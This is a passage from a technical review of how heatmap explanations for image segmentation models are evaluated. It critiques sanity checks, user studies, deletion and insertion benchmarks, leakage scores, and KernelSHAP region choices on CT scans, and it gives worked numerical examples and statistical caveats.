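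Passing the test proves even less. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a classifier, found that the heatmaps changed a lot after scrambling, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but they could still depend on them in the wrong way. In segmentation, for example, the predicted mask itself would pass if it were presented as the heatmap, because scrambling the weights ruins the mask, yet it explains nothing. The same is true of Seg-Grad-CAM at the last layer of a U-Net.

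Grad-CAM's good result for classifiers is therefore only weak evidence that Seg-Grad-CAM is reliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to models that draw boxes around objects, a task closer to segmentation, and reported that heatmaps for one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. As of 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues knew of no work on the limitations of explanation methods specifically in segmentation.

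### Heatmaps that somebody has altered

Judging a heatmap by eye also fails when someone has tampered with the image. Researchers had already shown that small changes to an image can alter a classifier's heatmap without changing its prediction. Gipiškis, Chiaro and colleagues (2023) studied attacks of this kind on segmentation in *The Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Semantic Segmentation in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Gipiškis's dissertation reports that such attacks can change a segmentation heatmap substantially while the image and the predicted mask look much the same to a person.

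The attack was harder to carry out than on classifiers, and some attempts left visible distortions. But when it works, a viewer sees no sign that anything is wrong. The experiments used gradient heatmaps, so they do not show whether other types are equally vulnerable.

### Asking people systematically

A more careful way to collect human judgements is to give several people the same questionnaire. This makes their opinions easier to compare, but a person can still be satisfied with an unfaithful heatmap.

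The survey cites only one source for its figure of two to five people per expert panel, a 2021 paper on explanations of tissue images. Panels that small provide little evidence. If five experts each choose between two methods and all prefer the same one, the probability of such agreement by chance is 1 in 16, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Showing each expert more images helps, but repeated answers from one person are not independent.

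Colin and colleagues ran the 1,150-person experiment that the survey cites. It concerned classifiers and asked people to predict the model's answers rather than rate the heatmaps. Participants, recruited online, saw five images with the model's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then guessed its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Each person saw only one type of explanation, and a control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model. After screening, the analysis included 723 participants across the three experiments.

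The usefulness score is the accuracy of people trained with heatmaps divided by that of people trained without them, combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
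| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

(Occlusion is the sliding-square method, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.)

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. In the second round, people trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its output correctly 86% of the time, compared with 66% for those without heatmaps. This is probably the best evidence that looking at heatmaps can reveal that a model depends on something unexpected.

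No method helped with the foxes, where the classifier had got half of the images wrong and the aim was to understand its mistakes. This is discouraging for segmentation, because Gipiškis and colleagues consider explanations most useful when the segmentation is incorrect. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show which regions the model relied on but not which features it used there. If the ears of both foxes are highlighted, the viewer still does not know which feature of the ears mattered. Their finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike supports this. Similarly, a segmentation heatmap that highlights the edge of a tumour does not show whether the model used brightness, texture or shape.

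The study also compared the heatmaps' usefulness with their faithfulness, which it measured with deletion tests. The relation was weak and possibly negative, so a heatmap's deletion score is not a reliable guide to whether people will learn anything from it.

These figures don't transfer directly to segmentation, because the participants were not experts and only had to choose between two labels. In a comparable segmentation experiment, they would have to predict a whole mask, or perhaps whether the model would miss a particular part of an object.

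Careful studies of this kind are rare throughout explainable AI. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites an earlier review in which 59% of papers had only an informal user study and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. In medicine, Babakov and colleagues argue that expert evaluations rarely include significance tests, which has led to overly optimistic conclusions about the methods' applicability. Many of the studies also left out basic details, such as what the interface looked like or whether participants were paid, and asked several questions with much the same purpose.

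## Deleting pixels: a 2026 benchmark on everyday photographs

Unlike visual inspection, a deletion test does not depend on anyone's opinion of a heatmap. Sakib and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark around deletion and insertion tests, which they adapted from those Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in their RISE paper.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For a classifier, the deletion test tracks the probability of the predicted class while setting the most important pixels to zero, batch by batch, until the image is blank. The score is the area under the resulting deletion curve (AUC):

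$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}=\int_0^1 f(x_{-q})\,dq.$$

Here $f$ is the class probability and $x_{-q}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels. A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 after the test removes 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.24. With a worse heatmap, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which gives an area of 0.54.

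The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image. A high area is good here because it means the class became recognisable early.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value in the deletion test and blur in the insertion test for practical reasons. A good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings and the little detail that remains, so blurring would barely lower the probability in a deletion test. In an insertion test, sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval patch that might look like a balloon.

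They ran both tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the classifier ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding-square method. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered images, came between RISE and Grad-CAM on both tests. In the original paper, both tests therefore ranked the four methods in the same order, and the order was the same with a second classifier, VGG16.

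### What changes for segmentation

For segmentation, Sakib and colleagues replace the class probability with the region score $s_c(x,M)$, the mean probability of class $c$ over the target region $M$. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) had made a similar change for models that draw boxes around objects, measuring how closely the model's output on a partly hidden image matched the original detection.

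It also matters whether the removed pixels lie inside the target region or in the context, so the benchmark tests the two separately. Sakib and colleagues remove the top-ranked 20% of pixels, replacing them with a mean value, once inside the target region and once outside it. If $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ are the two altered images, the target deletion drop (TDD) and off-target deletion drop (OTD) are

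$$\mathrm{TDD}=\frac{s_c(x,M)-s_c(x_{\text{in}},M)}{s_c(x,M)},\qquad \mathrm{OTD}=\frac{s_c(x,M)-s_c(x_{\text{out}},M)}{s_c(x,M)},$$

and leakage compares them:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\mathrm{OTD}}{\mathrm{TDD}}.$$

Suppose a model gives a dog a region score of 0.90. Removing the top pixels inside the dog lowers the score to 0.45, and removing the top pixels outside it lowers the score to 0.81. The target drop is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5 and the off-target drop is 0.09/0.90 = 0.1, so leakage is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The benchmark treats a large target drop as good and a large off-target drop or high leakage as bad.

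Removing a fixed 20% of pixels is quicker than tracing a whole curve but gives less information. Two heatmaps that select the same pixels for removal get the same score even if they rank those pixels in opposite orders. A method that does best at 20% might do worse than its rivals at 5%.

The photographs come from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes with 20 kinds of object, and SBD, which adds outlines to many more photographs from the VOC collection. Because the two datasets share a source, similar results on both are weaker evidence than similar results on unrelated datasets would be. The three pretrained networks are FCN, an early convolutional design for segmentation; DeepLabV3, which combines information from several distances around each pixel; and LRASPP, a small network for mobile devices.

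### Region masking wins on deletion

The benchmark compares four methods:

- Pooled gradients give each feature map one averaged weight, like Seg-Grad-CAM.
- Elementwise gradients keep a separate gradient for each cell, like Seg-XRes-CAM with its smallest window.
- Region masking hides parts of the photograph and measures how much the region score changes.
- Dual-Evidence Attribution, the authors' own proposal, fuses a gradient heatmap with the results of region masking. It strengthens areas where the two agree, and it keeps the masking evidence where the gradients are unstable.

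Region masking did best on deletion. Its target deletion drop was about 0.45 on SBD and 0.52 on VOC, roughly twice the drops for elementwise gradients (0.22 and 0.29). The fusion method also beat both gradient methods on deletion in all completed runs, but it takes longer because the network must also process the masked images.

Elementwise gradients were the fastest and most stable, with a stability score of 0.978 on both datasets, compared with about 0.82 for region masking. Sakib and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that visual inspection would not reveal.

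### An average change of more than 100%

The appendix reports the average "off-target absolute drop", which counts rises and falls in the score alike. The result for elementwise gradients looks very strange, at 0.268 on SBD but 0.982 on VOC, with a standard deviation of 1.228 across the six VOC runs.

The high VOC figure comes from a single network, DeepLabV3. Its value was about 2.565 in both runs, compared with about 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. Without DeepLabV3, the average would be 0.19. Sakib and colleagues call this a "backbone-specific concentration effect" (the backbone is the network under test) and note that one unlucky random seed can't explain it, since both seeds show it.

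The region score is a probability, so it cannot fall by more than 100% of its original value. The outlier's average change of 2.565 is therefore only possible if removing pixels outside an object sometimes made the network much more confident about it. The relative increase can easily be large when the original score is low. An increase from 0.10 to 0.36 counts as 2.6, while the same increase from 0.60 to 0.86 counts as only 0.43. A few objects that DeepLabV3 barely recognised could account for most of the average. A median, or separate averages for increases and decreases, would show whether this happened.

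In segmentation, it is not unusual for the score to rise when part of the image is replaced. In *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explained small squares of a predicted mask by replacing patches elsewhere in the image with patches from other images. They measured the effect on the square with Dice, averaged over 50 replacements per patch. On photographs of skin lesions, more patches raised Dice when replaced than lowered it for seven of the twelve networks tested. Some of this may be noise, because a patch with no real effect is about equally likely to appear to raise or lower Dice. But a measure that ignores the direction of the change can't distinguish surroundings the network needs from surroundings that confuse it.

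### Insertion gives a different order

The benchmark also reports insertion gain, the rise in the region score when the top-ranked pixels are added back to an image without them. The table shows the average gain and its standard deviation across runs. A higher gain is better.

| Method | SBD | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Elementwise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
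| Region masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
| Fusion | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

Region masking, the best method on deletion, came last on insertion on both datasets. According to Sakib and colleagues, insertion favours broad heatmaps, even when they are less selective on the other tests.

Research on classifiers found the same pattern. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that insertion starts far from the real image, so a spread-out heatmap helps by restoring more secondary information. In its experiments, sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and coarser ones did better on insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The sliding-square method, a close relative of region masking, scored below a random heatmap on three of the four classifiers,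 in one case by 0.154 to 0.233.

Both papers prefer deletion because it mostly tests images close to the original. The argument is sensible but also convenient, since both papers propose new methods and RISE was hard to beat on insertion.

The two tests can disagree even without any noise, because deletion shows whether the model can do without some pixels, while insertion shows what it can do with those pixels alone. For example, in a photograph of a train, either the front or the rear carriage might be enough for a region score of 0.45, and visible rails might double it to 0.90, though the rails alone score zero. A heatmap that ranks the rails first does well on deletion, because removing them halves the score, but badly on insertion, because restoring them to a blank image leaves the score at zero. A heatmap that ranks the front carriage first does badly on deletion, because the rear carriage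 makes up for the loss, but well on insertion. Both heatmaps describe something true about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that two closely related measures, one based on removing the highlighted features and one on keeping only those features, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

The deletion and insertion tests can disagree widely. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) used both on nine ways of explaining bird classifiers, and B-cos ViT came second on deletion and last on insertion. The comparison is rough because several of the explanations belong to different classifiers. A paper that reports only one of the tests can give a very incomplete picture.

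### Scoring a method by its own operation

Region masking has an advantage on the deletion test because the test closely resembles how the method makes its heatmap. The method hides part of the photograph and records how far the region score falls. The benchmark then hides the heatmap's top-ranked pixels and measures the fall in the same score. Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing pixels without removing any.

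*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests comparing heatmaps with the best possible ranking, which a brute-force search can find by trying removals and choosing those that most improve the test score. It notes that this ranking is related to occlusion, the family of methods that includes the sliding square. Region masking is thus a rough attempt to find the ranking that scores best on the deletion test.

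Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account. They show that eight common explanation methods all fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around an image, but use different kinds of altered image to do so. Occlusion switches features off completely, while plain gradients consider tiny continuous changes. If $f$ is the network, $g$ the simple model, $\xi$ a random alteration of the image $x_0$, and $\ell$ the error of the approximation, each method finds

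$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi),$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of alterations that the method uses. Their "no free lunch" theorem says that an explanation that fits one kind of alteration well will fit some other kind badly, unless the network is itself as simple as $g$. Choosing the alterations for a test therefore goes a long way towards choosing the winner.

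Suppose a region's brightness can vary from 0 to 1. The score is 0.9 when the brightness is at least 0.5, and below that it falls steadily to 0. In the original image the brightness is 1, so the gradient is zero because slightly dimming the region doesn't change the score, but blacking it out lowers the score by 0.9. A deletion test would favour the occlusion heatmap, while a test that dimmed the region by 5% would favour the gradient. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, so it applies only by analogy to the benchmark's two gradient methods, which, like Grad-CAM, work on feature maps.

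*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out that feature removal is used both to make explanations and to evaluate them. Researchers remove features in many ways, from filling in an average colour to generating realistic replacements, and the choice can affect which explanation method a deletion benchmark ranks first. The paper proposes a modified test that avoids this dependence and reports consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing features.

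The same problem affects the study by Jiang and colleagues, whose heatmaps rank patches by the effect of replacing them. To score the heatmaps, they disturbed the ten top-ranked regions and measured the effect on the segmentation. Their method averaged 0.373 on skin lesions, compared with 0.153 for MiSuRe and 0.086 for Seg-Grad-CAM. On retinal blood vessels, the averages were 0.616, 0.369 and 0.046. These large differences partly reflect how similar each method is to the test.

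The advantage doesn't guarantee a good score, though. In the experiments by Petsiuk and colleagues, the sliding-square method came last on deletion, behind Grad-CAM, even though it works by hiding parts of the image. Its squares were 64 by 64 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, which is probably too coarse to rank individual pixels well. Someone who wants to know what a network would do if part of an object were hidden may still reasonably prefer a heatmap made by region masking.

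So region masking probably finds pixels that matter, but its twofold advantage over elementwise gradients likely overstates how much more faithful it is. The same doubt applies to the fusion method, which adds evidence from region masking to the gradients. A fairer comparison would make the heatmaps with one kind of removal and test them with another, for example by hiding regions with grey to make a heatmap and pasting in patches from other photographs to score it.

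### When context counts as a fault

Leakage is harder to defend as a measure of faithfulness, because it penalises heatmaps that correctly show a reliance on context, as in the sky example. It can even give a wrong heatmap a better score than a correct one. Suppose a network uses water to recognise boats. Two heatmaps rank the pixels inside a boat equally well, and removing the top-ranked ones lowers the region score from 0.90 to 0.45, a target drop of 0.5. Outside the boat, the first heatmap correctly ranks the water highest. Removing the water lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.54, an off-target drop of 0.4, so leakage is 0.8. The second heatmap ranks an irrelevant corner of the sky highest, and removing that corner lowers the score only to 0.88, so leakage is about 0.04. The second heatmap scores far better because it misses the network's dependence on water.

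The authors' examples of failure raise the same question. They report that their fusion method sometimes highlights highly textured areas that often occur alongside the object, particularly when masking repeatedly reinforces those areas. But if hiding an area keeps changing the score, the network may really depend on it. Another possibility is that the network is reacting to the artificial patch. The leakage score can't tell these explanations apart. (The other type of failure they describe, where heatmaps cover thin structures and weak boundaries poorly, is a clearer fault if the network relies on those details.)

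Another problem is that leakage is a ratio of the two drops, so it can be high simply because the heatmap is poor inside the object. For example, a heatmap with a target drop of 0.01 and an off-target drop of 0.02 has a leakage of 2, ten times that of the dog example, although removing its top pixels outside the object has little effect.

The off-target drop is still useful if it is treated as a description of the network rather than a fault of the heatmap. A developer who sees a boat's score collapse when the water is deleted learns that the network relies on the water. Penalising the heatmap makes more sense if its only purpose is to show evidence within the object, but that is a requirement about location. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report location scores alongside deletion and insertion, and treat them as complementary rather than interchangeable.

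### How much could be chance

Sakib and colleagues report averages and standard deviations but no significance tests. This hardly matters for the main deletion result, because the gap between region masking and elementwise gradients on SBD is about 0.23, while the standard deviations across runs are below 0.03.

The insertion results are less clear. On SBD, pooled gradients lead elementwise gradients by 0.055, but both have standard deviations of almost 0.2. The fusion method comes third on SBD and second on VOC. Because all the methods explain the same networks, comparing them run by run could show a consistent difference that the overall spread hides.

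The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests. The six VOC runs cover three networks with two seeds each. If both seeds had given exactly the values reported for the off-target outlier, the standard deviation would be 1.228, which is the published figure. The second seed therefore added almost nothing for that measure, and the six runs are closer to three independent observations. The 11 completed SBD runs can't be split evenly among three networks, so at least one network counts for more than another. The standard deviations also describe differences between runs, not photographs, so they don't show how often a method would win on a new image.

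The results also lack a random heatmap for comparison. *ICE* (2026), a study of explanations for language models, argues that evaluations with only one type of alteration and no statistical tests cannot distinguish faithfulness from chance. It compares each explanation with random ones of the same size and reports how often the explanation does better, with a confidence interval. In tests on image classifiers, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common ways of removing pixels often separated real heatmaps from random ones poorly.

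A random baseline is particularly important for segmentation because the region score includes the pixels that the test has covered. If the covered pixels make up a fifth of a dog, and the network stops labelling them as dog but stays equally sure about the rest, the region score falls by 20% wherever those pixels are. Even a random heatmap would then get a target deletion drop of 0.20. Elementwise gradients scored 0.223 on SBD. A random heatmap might score a little lower than 0.20, since networks can often fill in small scattered gaps, but without testing one it is unclear how much of the 0.223 comes from the ranking and how much from covering part of the object. Averaging the probability only over the target pixels that remain visible would remove this direct effect.

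## Removing organs and blocks from CT scans: how the unit changes the score

The photograph benchmark ranked and removed individual pixels. A CT scan has too many voxels for that, so Brioso and colleagues removed whole regions instead. They kept the segmentation model and explanation method the same but divided the scans into regions in three ways, which changed one of their faithfulness scores more than fivefold.

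The model outlines lymph nodes and the spleen for radiotherapy in patients with blood cancers. Brioso and colleagues trained it on whole-body scans of 32 patients and explained its output on scans of eight others. For each explanation, an expert selects part of the predicted mask. The program then draws a box around that part, large enough to include every voxel that could affect the labels there, and leaves everything outside the box unchanged.

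### Shapley values for regions of a scan

The explanation method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among players who earned it together. Here the players are regions of the scan and the total is the region score. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when it joins a combination of other visible regions:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

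Here $U$ is the set of all $n$ regions and $v(S)$ is the region score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The fraction gives every order of adding the regions equal weight. Suppose the score is 0.6 with only the spleen visible, 0.9 with both the spleen and the stomach visible, and 0 otherwise. The spleen adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.75. The stomach adds 0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15.

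The number of combinations doubles with each extra region, so KernelSHAP tries only a sample of them and fits a weighted linear model to the scores. Sampling was hardly necessary for whole organs. A box typically contained about nine organs, which allow only 512 combinations, but Brioso and colleagues sampled 1,000. Trying every combination once would have given exact Shapley values in about half as many runs.

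Even exact Shapley values may not do best on a deletion test. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that a region's average contribution does not determine which regions to remove first. For example, suppose two regions together add 0.5 to the score, but only when both are visible, and a third adds 0.3 by itself. Their Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3, so the test removes the third region first and the score falls by 0.3, although removing either of the other two first would lower it by 0.5.

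### Three kinds of region and four scores

Brioso and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the box:

- **Whole organs.** TotalSegmentator, another segmentation model, outlines the organs, and each one becomes a region. Tissue without an organ label always stays in place.
- **Regular blocks.** Each voxel joins the nearest point of an evenly spaced lattice. The blocks ignore anatomy and fill the whole box.
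- **Split blocks.** These are the regular blocks cut along organ borders. Unlabelled tissue again stays in place.

The two kinds of block typically gave several hundred regions per box. To remove a region, the researchers set its voxels to the density of air.

They also compared four region scores. Each measures the model's output on the altered scan against its output on the intact scan, so none uses an annotated mask.

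- **True positive** adds up the target logits of voxels that the model labels as target both before and after the removal.
- **False positive** does the same for voxels that become target only after the removal, and makes the total negative.
- **Dice** measures the overlap between the masks before and after.
- **Soft Dice** rewards logits on the original target voxels and penalises logits on new ones.

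The formulas for all but Dice also divide by the size of the scored area. With these formulas, soft Dice equals the sum of the true positive and false positive scores. In the results, the false positive values are several times smaller than the true positive values, so soft Dice behaves much like the true positive score.

The name "false positive" is misleading because the score treats the model's prediction on the intact scan as correct. If the model wrongly labels part of the bowel as a lymph node in that scan, those voxels count as true positives as long as it still labels them that way after the removal. The intact scan therefore has a false positive score of zero, whatever mistakes the model made there. The score is useful for finding regions that stop the model from marking extra tissue, but it doesn't explain existing errors. The paper also describes the scored area as part of the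 predicted mask. No voxel there could be newly marked, so the score would always be zero. The reported values are not zero, so the scored area must have been larger.

### Two removal orders

To test an explanation, Brioso and colleagues removed the regions one by one in order of their Shapley values, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first. If $s(0)$ is the score of the intact scan and $s_{\text{most}}(k)$ and $s_{\text{least}}(k)$ are the scores after $k$ of $K$ removals in each order, then

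$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s(0)-s_{\text{most}}(k)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ABPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_{\text{least}}(k)-s_{\text{most}}(k)\big).$$

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the score when the most relevant regions are removed first. ABPC, the area between the perturbation curves, is the average gap between the scores when the least relevant regions are removed first and when the most relevant are. Higher values are better for both.

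Suppose a box has three regions and scores 0.9 when intact. Removing the most relevant region first gives scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and removing the least relevant first gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0. AOPC is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7, and ABPC is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.27.

Samek, Binder and colleagues introduced AOPC in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), where they tested heatmaps for image classifiers. They plotted each method's AOPC relative to that of a random order, and the gradient heatmaps did worse than random on one of their three datasets. The CT study has no random ranking, so its AOPC values lack that baseline. ABPC partly makes up for this because a random ranking scores zero on average.

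ABPC depends on the number of regions, however. The two curves always meet at the last step, when every removable region is gone, so that step adds nothing to ABPC. If the score stays between 0 and 1, ABPC cannot exceed 8/9 (about 0.89) with nine organs, but it can come very close to 1 with 300 blocks.

Blücher and colleagues' modified test uses the same kind of gap between two curves. However, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the test's rankings were not entirely consistent across a wider range of methods and replacements.

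### What rescaling can fix

A raw AOPC is hard to interpret because the best possible value varies. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one text classifier and 0.8 for another on the same data. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the limit for the first model and far below it for the second.

They show with a simple example that this can happen even when the explanations are perfect. Two models each add up four features and give a total of 1. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the features in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies more heavily on a single feature.

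Edin and colleagues therefore rescale AOPC between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can produce:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Both models in the example then score 1. In experiments with twelve language models, this often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model.

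Brioso and colleagues cite this work but rescale differently, setting the intact score to 1 and the score with every region removed to 0. This makes logits and Dice values easier to compare, but it leaves the two models in the example at 0.75 and 0.90, because their scores already run from 1 to 0. A normalised score in the CT study can therefore still depend on how the model's evidence is spread across the regions. For whole organs, the exact limits would have been feasible to compute, since the 512 combinations cover every possible order of removal.

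### Results on eight scans

The table gives averages over the eight scans.

| Region score | Measure | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Split blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | ABPC | 0.154 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Dice | Normalised ABPC | 0.587 | 0.839 | 0.696 |
| True positive | Normalised ABPC | 0.678 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| Soft Dice | Normalised ABPC | 0.623 | 0.779 | 0.757 |
| False positive | Normalised ABPC | 0.526 | 0.483 | 0.665 |

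Regular blocks did best on every score except the normalised false positive one. Their raw ABPC with Dice was 5.5 times that of whole organs, but normalisation reduced this to 1.4 times. On the normalised true positive score, they only just beat split blocks, 0.834 to 0.811. The results table gives no measure of spread, and with eight scans a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Brioso and colleagues call the trends preliminary.

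For false positives, rescaling reversed the order, moving split blocks from last to first. The raw ABPC was 0.00081 for regular blocks, 0.00041 for organs and 0.00026 for split blocks. Brioso and colleagues take the normalised result as a sign that split blocks better locate the parts of organs responsible for spurious labels. That may be right, but this score is awkward to rescale because its final value may not be its lowest. Extra target voxels might appear when half the box is blank and disappear when all of it is.

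The choice of regions also affects what a user can see. In the scan Brioso and colleagues show, different parts of the same organ had opposite effects on the false positive score. If, for example, one half of the liver contributes +0.3 and the other −0.2, and the effects add up, a map of whole organs shows only +0.1 and makes the liver look unimportant.

### When a block contains the target

Brioso and colleagues consider comparisons between kinds of region "not entirely fair". Regular blocks usually cover more of the scan, so removing one can lower the score more. More importantly, a block may contain the tissue the model is supposed to label. Removing a lymph node makes the model stop labelling it, which lowers the score even if the explanation reveals nothing else.

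The choice of unit can have a large effect on the score. Suppose five of 300 blocks contain the target region, and the explanation ranks those five first. Once the fifth block is removed, the target is gone and Dice stays at zero for the rest of the test. AOPC is then at least 296/300, or 0.987. The study's AOPC for regular blocks with Dice was 0.986. Ranking blocks by how much of the predicted mask they contain could give much the same result without any explanation method.

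Whole organs could not score nearly as high as regular blocks. Dividing the raw ABPC by the normalised one gives a rough estimate of how far Dice fell after every unit was removed. It fell by about 1.0 for regular blocks but only 0.29 for split blocks and 0.26 for organs. The model therefore still reproduced most of its original mask with every labelled organ blanked out, probably because many of the lymph nodes lie in unlabelled tissue, which was not removed. Even a perfect ranking of the organs could hardly have reached an AOPC much above 0.26, and the actual figure was 0.202.

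Removing whole organs does not always avoid the problem. TotalSegmentator outlines the spleen as an organ, so when the target region is in the spleen, removing the spleen removes the target too.

A fairer test would leave the target in place and rank only the regions around it, which is also closer to what a clinician might want to know. Another option is to keep the regions fixed and compare several explanation methods. Brioso and colleagues tested only KernelSHAP, and used the same kind of removal and the same region score to make and test each explanation. Their results therefore measure how much the regions matter, but not whether KernelSHAP is better than other methods.

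### Gradients against blocks

An earlier CT study, *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), does compare methods. The researchers trained a network to label 16 chest structures and tested explanations on 32 public and 127 private scans. In each of 100 rounds, they blanked 50,176 random voxels. They then calculated the correlation between the total importance of the blanked voxels and the fall in the region score.

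| Method | Public scans | Private scans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.213 | 0.248 |
| KernelSHAP with predicted organs | 0.158 | 0.040 |
| KernelSHAP with cubes | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Gradients were also much faster. On the public scans, a plain gradient took 12 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 14 minutes with organs and 71 minutes with cubes.

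This test has the opposite bias to the one in the 2026 study. KernelSHAP gives every voxel in a cube the same value. If a scan has 64 equal cubes, a random sample of 50,176 voxels usually includes within a few dozen of 784 from each. Every sample therefore has nearly the same mix of cubes, and the fall in the score depends mostly on which individual voxels are sampled. The correlation could be close to zero even if the cube values were exactly right. A gradient suits the test far better because it assigns a separate value to each voxel.

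KernelSHAP may also have had too few samples. The number of cubes is about 64 in the main text but 512 in the appendix. With 512 cubes, the 1,000 combinations Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried would be fewer than two per unknown value.

For their analysis, Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose SmoothGrad, which was less faithful than the plain gradient in this test but more stable. They added up the absolute importance of the voxels in each organ and divided it by the total for the scan. This makes a heatmap with millions of values readable, but the unit affects the result here too, because large organs contain more voxels. Even a heatmap of random noise would give the lungs a bigger share than the trachea. The faithfulness scores in the table describe the voxel heatmaps, not these shares.

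### Evidence from classifiers

Different regions are easier to compare fairly in studies of image classifiers, because researchers can apply the same pixel-by-pixel test to every heatmap. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tried over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three networks. Like Blücher and colleagues, they measured the gap between two curves, here using ten evenly spaced steps from the intact image to a fully covered one.

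The paper compares a square grid with superpixels, which group nearby pixels of similar colour. For four common ways of calculating importance, including those of LIME, SHAP and RISE, superpixels raised the average score by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The four calculations differed from one another by at most 1.2 points. These figures apply when all the pixels in a region get the same importance. When importance faded gradually between neighbouring regions, the choice of regions and the choice of calculation had about equal effects, so the paper somewhat overstates its conclusion that the regions matter more.

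The choice of which combinations to hide mattered even more. With the largest samples, the SHAP calculation scored 24.0% with random combinations and 18.8% with a scheme similar to KernelSHAP's default, which starts with combinations that hide almost nothing or almost everything.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) varied the regions more drastically while still using KernelSHAP. On ImageNet photographs, KernelSHAP's area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.223 with superpixels, 0.406 with regions made by a brightness threshold, and 0.126 with the paper's proposed regions, which are nested shapes of similar brightness. Grad-CAM scored 0.253, so whether KernelSHAP beat it depended on the choice of regions.

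## Keeping only the highlighted pixels: minimal regions and aerial images of buildings

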